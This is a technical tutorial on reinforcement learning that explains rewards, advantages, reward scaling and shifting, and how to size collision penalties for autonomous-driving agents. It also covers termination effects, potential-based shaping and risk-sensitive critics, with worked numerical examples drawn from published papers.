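# Penalties, Risk Measures and Constraints in Applied Reinforcement Learning

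## Rewards, returns and what a negative number tells a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it to make robots walk, steer simulated cars, play video games and train language models. In its standard form, the program searches for the behaviour with the highest average score. Engineers often want something slightly different, because some outcomes (a fall, a collision, a confident wrong answer) matter more than their effect on the average suggests. They use penalties, constraints and risk measures to make such outcomes count for more.

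All of them act on the same few parts. At each step the learner observes the *state* of its environment, for instance a robot's joint angles or the text written so far, and takes an *action*. Its *policy* is the learned rule that maps what it observes to a probability for each action. The environment, or a grader, then gives it a *reward*, which is a single number for that step. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, though some tasks simply continue. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

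G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, which gives the learner a mild incentive to reach rewards sooner. Discounting also shrinks penalties, so with the same γ, a crash penalty of −10 counts as −3.7 if it is 100 steps away and about −0.07 if it is 500 steps away.

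Reinforcement learning ranks policies by their return, averaged over everything that might happen. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) where possible discuss the return of a whole drive rather than the reward at each step, because they judge the return's consequences easier to analyse. They also note that motion planners and control engineers minimise a *cost*, which is the reward multiplied by −1. In constrained reinforcement learning, *cost* instead means a separate count of unwanted events with its own limit.

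### How a reward becomes a change in behaviour

Returns arrive late and vary a good deal from one attempt to the next. Most current methods for robots and games therefore also train a *critic*, an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from state s under the present policy. After each step the learner compares the critic's prediction with what actually came. The gap is the *temporal-difference error*:

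δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. Suppose the critic predicted a return of 3, the reward is +1 and the episode ends there, so that nothing follows. Then δ = 1 + 0 − 3 = −2. The learner moves the critic's prediction part of the way towards the new evidence, from 3 to 2.8 if the learning rate is 0.1.

The *advantage* of an action measures how much better or worse it is than the learner's baseline for that state. It is defined as Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In practice the learner has to estimate it. The shortest estimate is the temporal-difference error δ. The longest adds the discounted sum of all later temporal-difference errors to δ, which equals the whole observed return minus V(s). Murphy explains that a short estimate is biased by the critic's errors and a long one is noisy,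 so a common technique takes a weighted mixture of estimates of different lengths.

The advantage then drives the change in the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most commonly used estimate of the *policy gradient*, and with a step size η it becomes this update:

θ ← θ + η × average of ( Â ∇ log π(a | s) )

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move those parameters to make action a more likely in state s, and Â is the estimated advantage. The update moves the parameters in that direction if Â is positive and in the opposite direction, making the action less likely, if Â is negative.

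The formula would still be right on average with the raw return in place of Â. The probabilities of all the actions must sum to one, so adding a constant to every return does not change the average update. But a single update can move the policy far in the wrong direction. For example, a learner might choose between two equally likely actions with returns of 101 and 99, using a step size of 0.1 and a policy that stores one preference number for each action and converts the pair into probabilities with the standard softmax function. If it tries the worse action first, one update with the raw return raises that action's probability from 50% to above 99.99%. With a baseline of 100 subtracted, the action's advantage is −1, so its probability falls to 47.5%.

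Applied work often uses two algorithms with these parts. Schulman and colleagues introduced *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which makes several updates from each batch of experience. It removes the incentive to raise the probability of an action with a positive advantage, or lower that of an action with a negative advantage, by more than a set fraction of its old value, often 20%. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm of the same name (SAC), which reuses stored experience and maximises the return plus a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices.

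### Four things that go by the name of negative signal

Practitioners speak of a "negative signal" when they mean any of four quantities, and the four can disagree in sign.

A negative *reward* is a number below zero that the environment or grader gives at one step. It does not necessarily indicate failure. In PuckWorld, a test problem in *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the learner pushes a puck towards a moving target and receives a reward proportional to minus the distance between them, so no reward is ever above zero, however well it plays. A negative *return* means that the discounted total of the rewards is below zero, which in PuckWorld is true of excellent play as well as bad. A negative *temporal-difference error* means that one step went worse than the critic predicted. A negative *advantage* makes the action less likely, and of the four quantities, only the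 advantage sets the direction of the policy-gradient update.

The table shows four short cases at γ = 0.99. All figures are for the first step, and the advantage is the observed return minus the critic's prediction.

| What happens | Reward | Return | Temporal-difference error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 where the critic predicted 3; the episode ends | +1 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 where the critic predicted −3; the episode ends | −1 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
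| −1 where the critic predicted 8; then +10, which the critic foresaw | −1 | +8.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| +1 where the critic predicted 3; then +5, where the critic foresaw 0 | +1 | +5.95 | −2 | +2.95 |

In the last case, the critic estimated the next state's value as 0, so the step initially seemed worse than expected. The action had turned out well by the end of the episode, so the update makes it more likely.

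Unlike rewards, exact advantages also average to zero over the policy's own choices in a state, so if one action is better than the policy's average, another must be worse. Unless every action the policy might take is equally good, some advantages will be negative even when all rewards are positive, and some will be positive even when all rewards are negative. The number of negative terms in a reward function is therefore a poor guide to how often the learner lowers an action's probability.

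### Scaling and shifting

The sign and size of a reward are partly a matter of convention. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant multiplies every return by that constant, so the best policy doesn't change. A penalty's size therefore matters only relative to the other rewards. For example, a penalty of −100 with a goal reward of +10 defines the same task as a penalty of −10 with a goal reward of +1.

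SAC is an exception because its entropy bonus does not grow with the rewards. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that scaling the rewards has the same effect as changing the temperature, the weight on that bonus. In the exact solution, an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the temperature. With α = 1 and two actions whose Q values differ by 1, the policy picks the better one about 73% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises the odds of picking it to roughly 22,000 to 1.

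Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in a task that never ends. Each policy's return rises by c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a policy that receives −1 per step has a return of −100, and one that receives −0.5 per step has a return of −50. Adding 1 to every reward changes the returns to 0 and +50. The second policy is still ahead by 50, even though no reward or return is negative any more. The ranking also stays the same when episodes have a fixed length, because every policy collects the constant the same number of times. Over 100 steps at γ = 0.99, adding 1 per step raises every return by about 63.4.

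Papers often omit the condition under which adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), a paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, concludes in a proof sketch that shifting rewards never affects the optimal policy, but the proof starts from an equation in which every state has a successor. If the learner's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts, the constant is added more times in a longer episode, and the ranking of policies can change.

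Even when the best policy stays the same, the speed at which a learner finds it may change. Naik and colleagues attribute this to the part of each value that is the same in every state, which equals the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. Their smallest example is a loop of three states in which one transition gives a reward of +3 and the others give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.99 the three values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. These differ by only one or two around a shared offset of 100, so a small percentage error in the offset is enough to hide the differences. Subtracting the average reward from each reward first changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

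They tested the idea on a queueing task in which the learner accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. The learner used Q-learning, a method that learns Q(s, a) and picks the action with the highest estimate. At γ = 0.99, the values it learned had a typical magnitude of about 268 without subtracting a running estimate of the average reward, and 0.42 with the subtraction. The team then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The five resulting versions of the task share the same best policy, but plain Q-learning behaved very differently on them. With the subtraction, the learning curves were similar on all five. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) extended the test to a wider set of algorithms and found that the subtraction improved or maintained the performance of every one.

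The direction of a shift also matters. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, found that subtracting a constant from every reward made Q-learning explore a grid world much faster, enough to beat a standard exploration method that counts visits. This is probably because an untrained critic predicts values near zero, so if the shift pushes all true values below zero, actions the learner hasn't tried look better than those it has. A positive shift keeps the learner close to familiar actions.

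None of this gives a reliable method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a learner adjusts the settings of a genetic algorithm while it runs. Combining a reward shift with rescaling by problem size did slightly worse on average than the shift alone, and was competitive only on some of the smaller problems.

### What the average leaves out

Scaling and shifting rewards changes the numbers, but the goal is still the highest average return, which has several faults. The average counts only what is in the reward, so a collision that doesn't affect the reward doesn't count until someone adds a collision or failure penalty. It weighs equal gains and losses equally, whereas uneven reward shaping gives losses more weight. A large enough gain can offset any amount of harm. A constraint limits the harm, and a Lagrange multiplier increases the penalty for as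 long as the policy exceeds that limit. A certain return of 0 and a coin toss between −100 and +100 have the same average, but a distributional critic can tell them apart because it predicts the whole spread of returns. A disaster with a probability of one in a thousand gets only a thousandth of the weight in the average. Conditional value at risk gives bad outcomes more weight by averaging over only the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

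## Setting the size of a collision or failure penalty

The size of a collision penalty determines how much crash risk is worth taking in exchange for the rest of the reward. An engineer can choose it in four steps. The first is to decide how high the crash rate would have to be before staying parked was better than driving. The second is to calculate the penalty that gives driving and staying parked the same expected return at that crash rate. The third is to calculate the returns of a few simple trips, including what the learner gains or loses when an episode ends early, and check that they rank the trips correctly. The last is to start training with a smaller penalty and raise it to the chosen size, because a learner that faces the full penalty while it still crashes on most trips may stop moving.

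### The break-even rule

Suppose a completed trip is worth G, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash is worth −P. If the learner crashes with probability q, driving has an average return of

(1 − q)G − qP

This equals the return of staying parked when

P = G(1 − q)/q

Suppose a 10 km trip is worth 1 and driving should stop being worthwhile at one crash per million kilometres. The crash probability per trip, q, is then 1 in 100,000, so the break-even penalty P is about 100,000. At that crash rate, the learner does better to stay parked if the penalty is larger than P and to drive if it is smaller.

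The rule also gives the crash probability up to which a given reward favours driving, which is G/(G + P). In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the car receives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Taken alone, these values favour driving over staying parked up to a 71% chance of hitting a vehicle, or a 62.5% chance of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The car also receives reward for speed and forward progress before it crashes, so the tolerated risk is probably higher still unless something outside the reward limits it.

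The simple formula usually needs corrections for real rewards. If staying parked has a return of I instead of 0, the break-even penalty becomes ((1 − q)G − I)/q, so penalizing the car for standing still lowers I and raises the crash penalty needed. If the car typically collects part of the trip's reward before it crashes, that part must be added to P.

Discounting raises the penalty needed to deter a risky move when the gain comes early and the crash comes late. Suppose a move gains 1 immediately and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a crash 100 steps later. The break-even penalty is 1,000 without discounting and about 2,700 at γ = 0.99, because discounting reduces the crash's weight to 37%. The effect reverses if the reward comes only on arrival. At the same γ, a crash 100 steps before the car would have arrived counts 2.7 times as much, relative to the arrival reward, as it would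 without discounting.

### Auditing a reward on paper

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to published rewards for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 closely, but could score only nine of those because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth. For each reward, they estimated the undiscounted return of completing a drive, of driving well until a crash halfway, and of staying parked.

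Almost anyone would rank the crash last, but seven of the nine reward functions gave it a higher return than staying parked. The table shows four of the nine.

| Task | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn at an intersection | −10 | −10.1 | −1 | +0.8 |
| Roundabout | −10 | +601.5 | −50 | +1,225 |
| Highway | −10 | +673.9 | 0 | +1,357.9 |
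| Town driving with a motion planner | −50 | +174.8 | −3,711.2 | +549.6 |

Three of these rewards have the same penalty of −10, but only the left-turn reward ranks the trips correctly. It gives 1 for arriving and subtracts 0.01 per step. The roundabout reward adds the car's speed at every step, so the car has accumulated more than 600 by the halfway point, and a penalty of 10 barely changes the total. The penalty there would have to exceed about 660 before staying parked scored higher than a guaranteed crash.

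This test is easy to pass, so Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which each reward breaks even. For the left turn, they solved −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), where p is the probability of completing the turn, and found p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly one turn in six. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so this is one crash every 0.11 km. Breaking even at one crash per million kilometres would require a penalty of about 90 million instead of 10.

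For comparison, Knox and colleagues took police-reported crash rates for US drivers aged 16 to 17, the age group that crashes most often, and multiplied them by 37 to estimate the rate for legally drunk drivers of that age. Even the strictest of the nine rewards broke even at one crash per 1.02 km, about 2,000 times that estimate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by road safety standards.

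The audit dates from 2021 and scored rewards from 2017 to 2020, so its counts describe older research. The likely cause of the low penalties may well persist, however. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the learner behaved acceptably. That procedure finds a penalty that works for training, which may be far below one that reflects the harm of a crash. Repeating the audit on a newer paper takes only arithmetic, but it requires the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the 10 closely examined papers had published all four.

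### What ending the episode costs

Many environments end the episode at a crash. This acts as a penalty even if the reward function doesn't include one, because the learner loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. If it was earning r per step in a task that would otherwise continue, the loss is about r/(1 − γ), or 100r at γ = 0.99.

In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026) penalize a crash only through the loss of future reward. At each step, their simulated race car receives five times the square of its throttle setting, minus 2 if it flips the steering from one extreme to the other. Touching the track boundary ends the episode without any further penalty. They estimate the reward lost in a crash at roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 with their discount factor. The factor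 of five raises this to 500 at full throttle. The resulting policy drove a one-tenth-scale car around unfamiliar tracks 12% faster than a human demonstration.

They argue that an explicit penalty makes the car drive too cautiously and stay too far from the walls, and they include a version with a penalty of −1 in their comparisons. Next to a loss of up to 500, an extra −1 barely changes the expected return. If it does make the car too cautious, the effect probably arises early in training, when the car crashes soon whatever it does and has little future reward to lose. The loss from a crash starts small and grows as the policy improves, which is also the main attraction of relying on termination.

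The drawback is that the engineer can't set this penalty separately from the reward for driving. Suppose a car could earn 10% more reward per step by driving more aggressively. At γ = 0.99, doing so would increase its expected return as long as it crashed less than about once every 990 steps. A racing team might accept that crash rate in simulation, but it would be far too high on a road.

Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) again used no collision penalty in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up aimed at road safety. They trained a car to dodge oncoming race cars in simulation, then tested it at a scaled intersection with 10 trials per direction. It avoided the other car 8 times when that car came from the right, 7 times from the left and 6 times head-on. A conventional optimisation-based controller did so 7, 6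 and 1 times, respectively. Termination was evidently enough to teach some avoidance, though the trials did not compare it with an explicit penalty.

Designers can also combine an explicit penalty with ending the run. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes simulated cars that each draw a collision coefficient at random between 0 and 1. A collision ends a car's run only if the car's coefficient is at least 0.5. The explicit penalty grows with speed. At 20 metres per second, a car with a coefficient of 0.5 loses 1.5, as much as it earns from six waypoints, and then forfeits its future rewards.

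Termination has the opposite effect when the rewards ahead are negative, because the learner avoids them by ending the episode. At γ = 0.99, an immediate crash with a penalty of 50 that ends the episode gives a return of −50, while receiving −1 per step forever gives −100. The town-driving reward in the table is an extreme case, since a car that sits still until time runs out has a return of −3,711, while the penalty for a collision is only 50.

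Hao (2026) may have encountered the same problem in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. A simulated robot arm reaches for a goal past two pillars that it cannot observe. At every step it loses reward for its distance from the goal, plus a fixed 0.05, plus 0.2 if it is inside a pillar. It receives a bonus of 5 on arrival. In preliminary runs a collision ended the episode, and a policy trained without an extra penalty for coming close to the pillars collapsed to a 100% collision rate. Hao does not explain the collapse, but the fixed penalty alone adds up to 5 over 100 steps. If the preliminary runs used the same weights, an arm that had not yet learned to reach the goal could lose less reward by colliding early than by continuing.

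Hao solved this by letting the arm pass through the pillars and penalizing it for every step inside them. An engineer who still wants a crash to end the episode can instead make the crash penalty larger than the worst return the learner could avoid by crashing, or add a constant reward to each step so that continuing is worth more than stopping. If a time limit exists only to keep training short, the learner shouldn't count it as a real ending, or running out of time will have the same effect on future reward as a crash.

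### Why cars freeze

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained cars in GPUDrive, a simulator built on traffic scenes Waymo recorded on real roads. One policy controls all the learning cars in a scene. A car receives +1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 each time it collides or leaves the road. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

GPUDrive has three settings for what happens after a collision. Under "ignore", which Cornelisse and colleagues used, the car keeps driving. Without discounting, a car that collides once and then reaches its goal gets a total of 0.25, which is better than the 0 for never moving. With discounting, the total measured from the moment of the collision is positive only if the car reaches its goal within 28 steps, or 2.8 seconds. A second collision makes the total negative in any case.

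Under "remove", the car disappears and can no longer reach its goal, so the reward needs no explicit penalty. But early in training, most cars are removed within 10 steps, so the simulator spends much of its time on resets and the learner rarely encounters situations that come later in a drive. Under "stop", the car stays where it crashed. This is closest to a real collision, but the other cars have to learn to drive around the wreck. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a version of this setting that also stops cars that leave the road or run a red light.

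The "ignore" setting can cause cars to freeze. A car that moves at random is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal. As Cornelisse and colleagues explain, the critic becomes too pessimistic and most advantages are negative, so the updates make actions such as accelerating less likely. The cars learn to stay on the road by not moving, so they never learn that reaching the goal earns a reward.

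The number of negative advantages probably matters less than how driving compares with standing still. Suppose random driving leads to one collision in 90% of episodes and to the goal in 2%. Its average return is 0.02 − 0.675, or about −0.66, while a stationary car gets 0. Even if training recentres the advantages on zero, as PPO implementations commonly do, standing still is above average and accelerating is below it. By the break-even rule, driving isn't worth the penalty at the learner's current crash rate.

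In some cases, standing still is the best policy under the reward. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trained two baselines whose only reward was a penalty for collisions. In testing, both averaged about 0.4 km/h and completed 1% of their routes. They gained nothing from driving, so no penalty above zero, however small, would have made them move. Another baseline was rewarded for balancing collision avoidance against speed, lane keeping and smooth steering. It averaged 21.4 km/h but reached its destination without a collision in only 8% of episodes.

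Cornelisse and colleagues avoided freezing by using an entropy bonus, which made the cars explore enough to reach some goals early on. In 10,000 scenes not used in training, 99.8% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. These figures include many cars that started almost at their goals. The researchers estimate that the cars still crash about once every 30 minutes, far more often than human drivers.

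That collision rate is low for a reward under which reaching the goal with one collision can still score higher than staying parked. The break-even rule compares driving with staying parked, but a car can usually also brake or steer around the obstacle. If doing so barely reduces the rest of its return, even a small penalty is enough to make it worthwhile. The rule shows how much collision risk is worth taking under a given reward when avoiding collisions would greatly reduce the return, but it doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash.

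### Working up to the full penalty

The main practical objection to realistic penalties is that they can make an agent freeze. If the penalty reflects the true harm of a crash, an unskilled agent correctly learns that it isn't safe enough to drive, and it gets stuck not driving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that the true reward is part of the task and shouldn't depend on how good the current policy is. A designer should first set the reward to match the risk tolerance that the real world requires, and then use other means to help the agent learn to meet it.

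One option is to start from a better policy, which may already crash rarely enough for driving to be worthwhile. Another is to add extra reward of a kind that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues also suggest starting with a low collision penalty and gradually raising it to its true value, so that the learner ends up training on the intended reward.

The break-even rule indicates how quickly the penalty can rise. For a trip worth 1, with staying parked worth 0, driving remains worthwhile up to these penalties:

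| Crash probability per trip | Highest penalty at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.001% | 99,999 |

An engineer can measure the crash rate during training and keep the penalty somewhat below the matching value. A Lagrange multiplier automates a similar adjustment.

Song, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in three stages. The car first learned to race alone. They then added an opponent and a collision penalty equal to 0.005 times the square of the car's speed, and in the third stage they doubled that weight to 0.01. Learning to race first led to faster training and a better final policy than training on overtaking from the start, though that comparison tests the order of the tasks more than the rising penalty. In its fastest run, the car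 trained with the doubled weight overtook all five opponents sooner than an expert human player did, but it collided more often.

Their learner reused stored experience, and they stress that the buffer needs a fixed size and must discard the oldest data first. This matters whenever the penalty changes during training, because stored rewards include the old penalty until the learner discards them or the engineer recalculates them.

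Knox and colleagues proposed their schedule without testing it, and left a demonstration to future work. Even with a schedule, a very large penalty makes returns noisy. At one crash in 100,000 trips, a penalty of 100,000 lowers the average return by only 1 but gives the returns a standard deviation of about 316. Estimating the average to within 0.1 would take around 10 million trips. Most batches of experience contain no crash, and when one does, the crash can dominate the update. This is a reason to train with a smaller penalty and check the crash rate separately, as long as nobody takes the smaller penalty as a measure of how much risk is acceptable.

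### Signs that the penalty is wrong

A policy can have a high success rate even when the collision penalty is too low. In Hao's task, the arm can pass through the pillars, so a policy that collides in 80% of episodes still reaches the goal in nearly 100% of them. Hao therefore records whether the arm reached the goal and whether it collided in each episode. If the arm often reaches the goal after colliding, that suggests the penalty is too low, and if it often runs out of time without colliding, that suggests the penalty is too high.

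| What to check | Penalty too low | Penalty too high |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on paper | A crash halfway scores above staying parked | Driving scores below staying parked at the learner's current crash rate |
| How episodes end | Arrivals after a collision, or early crashes that cut off negative rewards | Time-outs without a collision |
| Movement | Cutting close to obstacles | Speed near zero, or long detours |
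| Training curves | Return rises but the collision rate doesn't fall | Return settles at the value of staying parked |

The signs in the right-hand column can also mean that the reward gives the learner too little incentive to move, as with the two baselines in *DriveMind*. A short training run with a lower penalty helps to distinguish this from a penalty that is too large. If the car still doesn't move, the problem is in the reward for driving or in exploration.

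A larger collision penalty isn't always the right fix for cutting close to obstacles either. With a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar, Hao's arm cleared the pillars by an average of 9.6 mm. The average was 9.9 mm with a penalty of 5 and 17.3 mm with a penalty of 10. When Hao then tested the arms with pillars almost twice as wide as in training, only 2 of the 10 trained with the highest penalty still reached the goal without a collision at least half the time. A collision penalty is zero whether the arm misses a pillar narrowly or widely, so it provides no incentive to leave a margin. Adding a penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar, with the collision penalty back at 0.2, increased the average clearance to 47.9 mm. All 30 arms trained this way passed the test with the wider pillars, but their paths were about 19% longer.

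## Rewarding gains and punishing losses unequally

Hao's penalty for coming close to a pillar is a form of reward shaping, because it scores behaviour that should help rather than the outcome itself. Engineers often use shaping to speed up learning by rewarding progress towards a goal, and must then decide how much to penalise moving away from it.

Gains and losses can count unequally in the written reward or in the learner's update. The reward might give +1 for each metre of progress and −2 for each metre of retreat. The update can give more weight to results that are worse than the critic predicted than to results that are better. Engineers call both methods "asymmetric", but uneven rewards change the value of even a fully predictable outcome, while uneven weights matter only when outcomes are uncertain.

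### Why a bicycle rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, the learner earned reward on the way towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

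Klassen reproduces the problem with small numbers. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +100, and a move in the right direction adds 3. A step forward therefore gives +2 and a step back gives −1, so the learner gains 1 every two steps by going back and forth. Without discounting, it can repeat this until it has gained more than the reward for reaching the goal. Discounting prevents this only if it is strong enough. Stepping back and forth forever is worth about 51 at γ = 0.99, which is less than the goal, and about 501 at γ = 0.999, which is far more.

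Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such loops. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. Each step then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example of *potential-based shaping*, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. Without discounting, shaping therefore adds 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtracts 3 from the reward for a step back. The total reward for one step forward and one step back is −2, the same as before shaping.

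The same cancellation happens on any route. Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If γ = 1 and the route ends where it started, the total is zero. If γ is below 1, a single loop leaves a remainder, but the total over an endless run is always −Φ(s₀). The learner can't change its starting state, so it can't gain anything by looping.

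If the designer leaves γ out of the formula while the learner discounts at 0.99, a step forward adds 3 and the step back subtracts only 2.97 after discounting, so the loop again yields a small net reward. The potential should be zero in every state that ends an episode. Otherwise the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in the return, and a learner that crashes close to the goal keeps the reward for getting close.

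Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy. Shaping changes the value of each action from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. V(s) also falls by Φ(s), so exact advantages don't change even though many of the rewards may change sign. Conversely, they proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

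A good potential approximates the return the best policy would get from each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner whose initial Q values include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. This kind of shaping therefore gives the critic a head start without favoring any particular way of doing the task.

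Applied work often uses shaping that lacks the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successes in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed shaped the reward, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane. One paper penalized lane changes, which would discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

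### When retreat costs more than progress earns

An obvious fix for the bicycle is to make the penalty for moving back larger than the reward for moving forward. With +1 per metre forward and −2 per metre back, going one metre forward and one metre back gives a total of −1, so the agent no longer gains reward by riding in loops.

Splitting the reward into two parts makes the side effect clear. Without discounting, a reward of +1 for each metre forward and −2 for each metre back equals potential-based shaping of +1 and −1, which is harmless, plus a penalty of 1 for each metre of retreat. The original bicycle reward, +1 forward and 0 back, equals the same shaping plus a bonus of 1 for each metre of retreat, which explains why the agent rode in circles.

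The extra penalty for moving away from the goal discourages useful detours, and it can make the learner less careful even when the designer intended the opposite. Suppose arriving is worth 20. The direct route fails 15% of the time, just before the goal, while a safe route first requires backing up 5 metres. Without shaping, the direct route is worth 17 and the safe one 20. Potential-based shaping changes both by the same amount, so the safe route remains better. The uneven reward subtracts an extra 5 from the safe route, which brings it down to 15, and the learner takes the direct route.

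Penalizing retreat makes sense if retreat itself does harm, as reversing a lorry in a crowded yard might. It is then an ordinary penalty, and the designer can set its size according to the harm. Clipping a robot's total reward for each step so that it is never negative also treats gains and losses unequally, and can change the task in a similar way.

### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a different approach in 2002, which leaves the reward alone and changes the learner. As Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the critic's update becomes

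V(s) ← V(s) + α(1 − κ)δ if δ ≥ 0

V(s) ← V(s) + α(1 + κ)δ if δ < 0

Here α is the learning rate, δ is the temporal-difference error and κ is a number between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the learner risk-averse, a negative κ makes it risk-seeking, and κ = 0 gives the ordinary update.

Suppose an action pays +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin, and the episode then ends. The learned value v settles where upward and downward updates balance:

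½(1 − κ)(1 − v) = ½(1 + κ)(1 + v)

The solution is v = −κ. With κ = 0.5, the critic assigns the coin a value of −0.5, although its average payoff is 0, so the learner would choose a certain loss of 0.4 over tossing it.

If the outcome is certain, κ has no effect on the final value, because once the critic predicts the outcome correctly there are no more surprises to weight. The table compares doubling every negative reward with giving negative surprises twice the weight of positive ones (κ = 1/3).

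| Outcome, without discounting | Average | Negative rewards doubled | Negative surprises weighted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| +1, then −1, both certain | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Coin toss: +1 or −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| Coin toss: +11 or +9 | 10 | 10 | 9.67 |

The last row adds 10 to both payoffs of the coin toss in the row above. Doubling negative rewards now has no effect, because no reward is negative. The weighted critic still subtracts a third of a point, because its adjustment depends on the spread of outcomes, not on whether they are above or below zero.

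### What the learned value means

Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, proved what such a critic learns when it repeatedly sees independent draws of the same bounded reward and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Its value converges to an *expectile*, the point v at which

(1 − κ) × average excess above v = (1 + κ) × average shortfall below v

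Both averages include all outcomes, counting those on the other side of v as zero. When κ = 0, the expectile is the mean. An expectile depends on how far outcomes fall from v, unlike a quantile, which depends only on how many fall on each side.

Their work also gives a practical interpretation of κ. For positive κ, the expectile is the lowest average obtainable by multiplying the odds of some set of outcomes by up to (1 + κ)/(1 − κ). At κ = 0.5 that factor is 3, and tripling the odds of losing the coin toss gives a 75% chance of −1 and a 25% chance of +1, which averages −0.5, as before.

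The rule does little about rare disasters. In the break-even calculation for a crash penalty, setting κ = 0.5 has the same effect as tripling the penalty, and even κ = 0.99 multiplies it by only 199. The left-turn reward that Knox and colleagues audited needed a penalty about nine million times larger to break even at one crash per million kilometres, so uneven weights could not have replaced a realistic penalty.

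Ordinary noise, however, can make the critic very cautious, because the critic applies the weights at every step to a next-state value that already includes the same adjustment. For 100 coin tosses without discounting, a critic with κ = 0.5 learns a value of −50, even though the total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 10. Applying the weights once to the total would give about −4.4. A κ that works well on short episodes may therefore make the critic far too pessimistic on long, noisy ones.

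An older way to build in caution is *exponential utility*, which replaces the average return with

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

where E means the average over outcomes and G is the return. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show that for small β this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. They write it for costs, where a positive β is cautious. For rewards, a negative β is. With β = −1, a coin toss for ±1 is worth −0.43.

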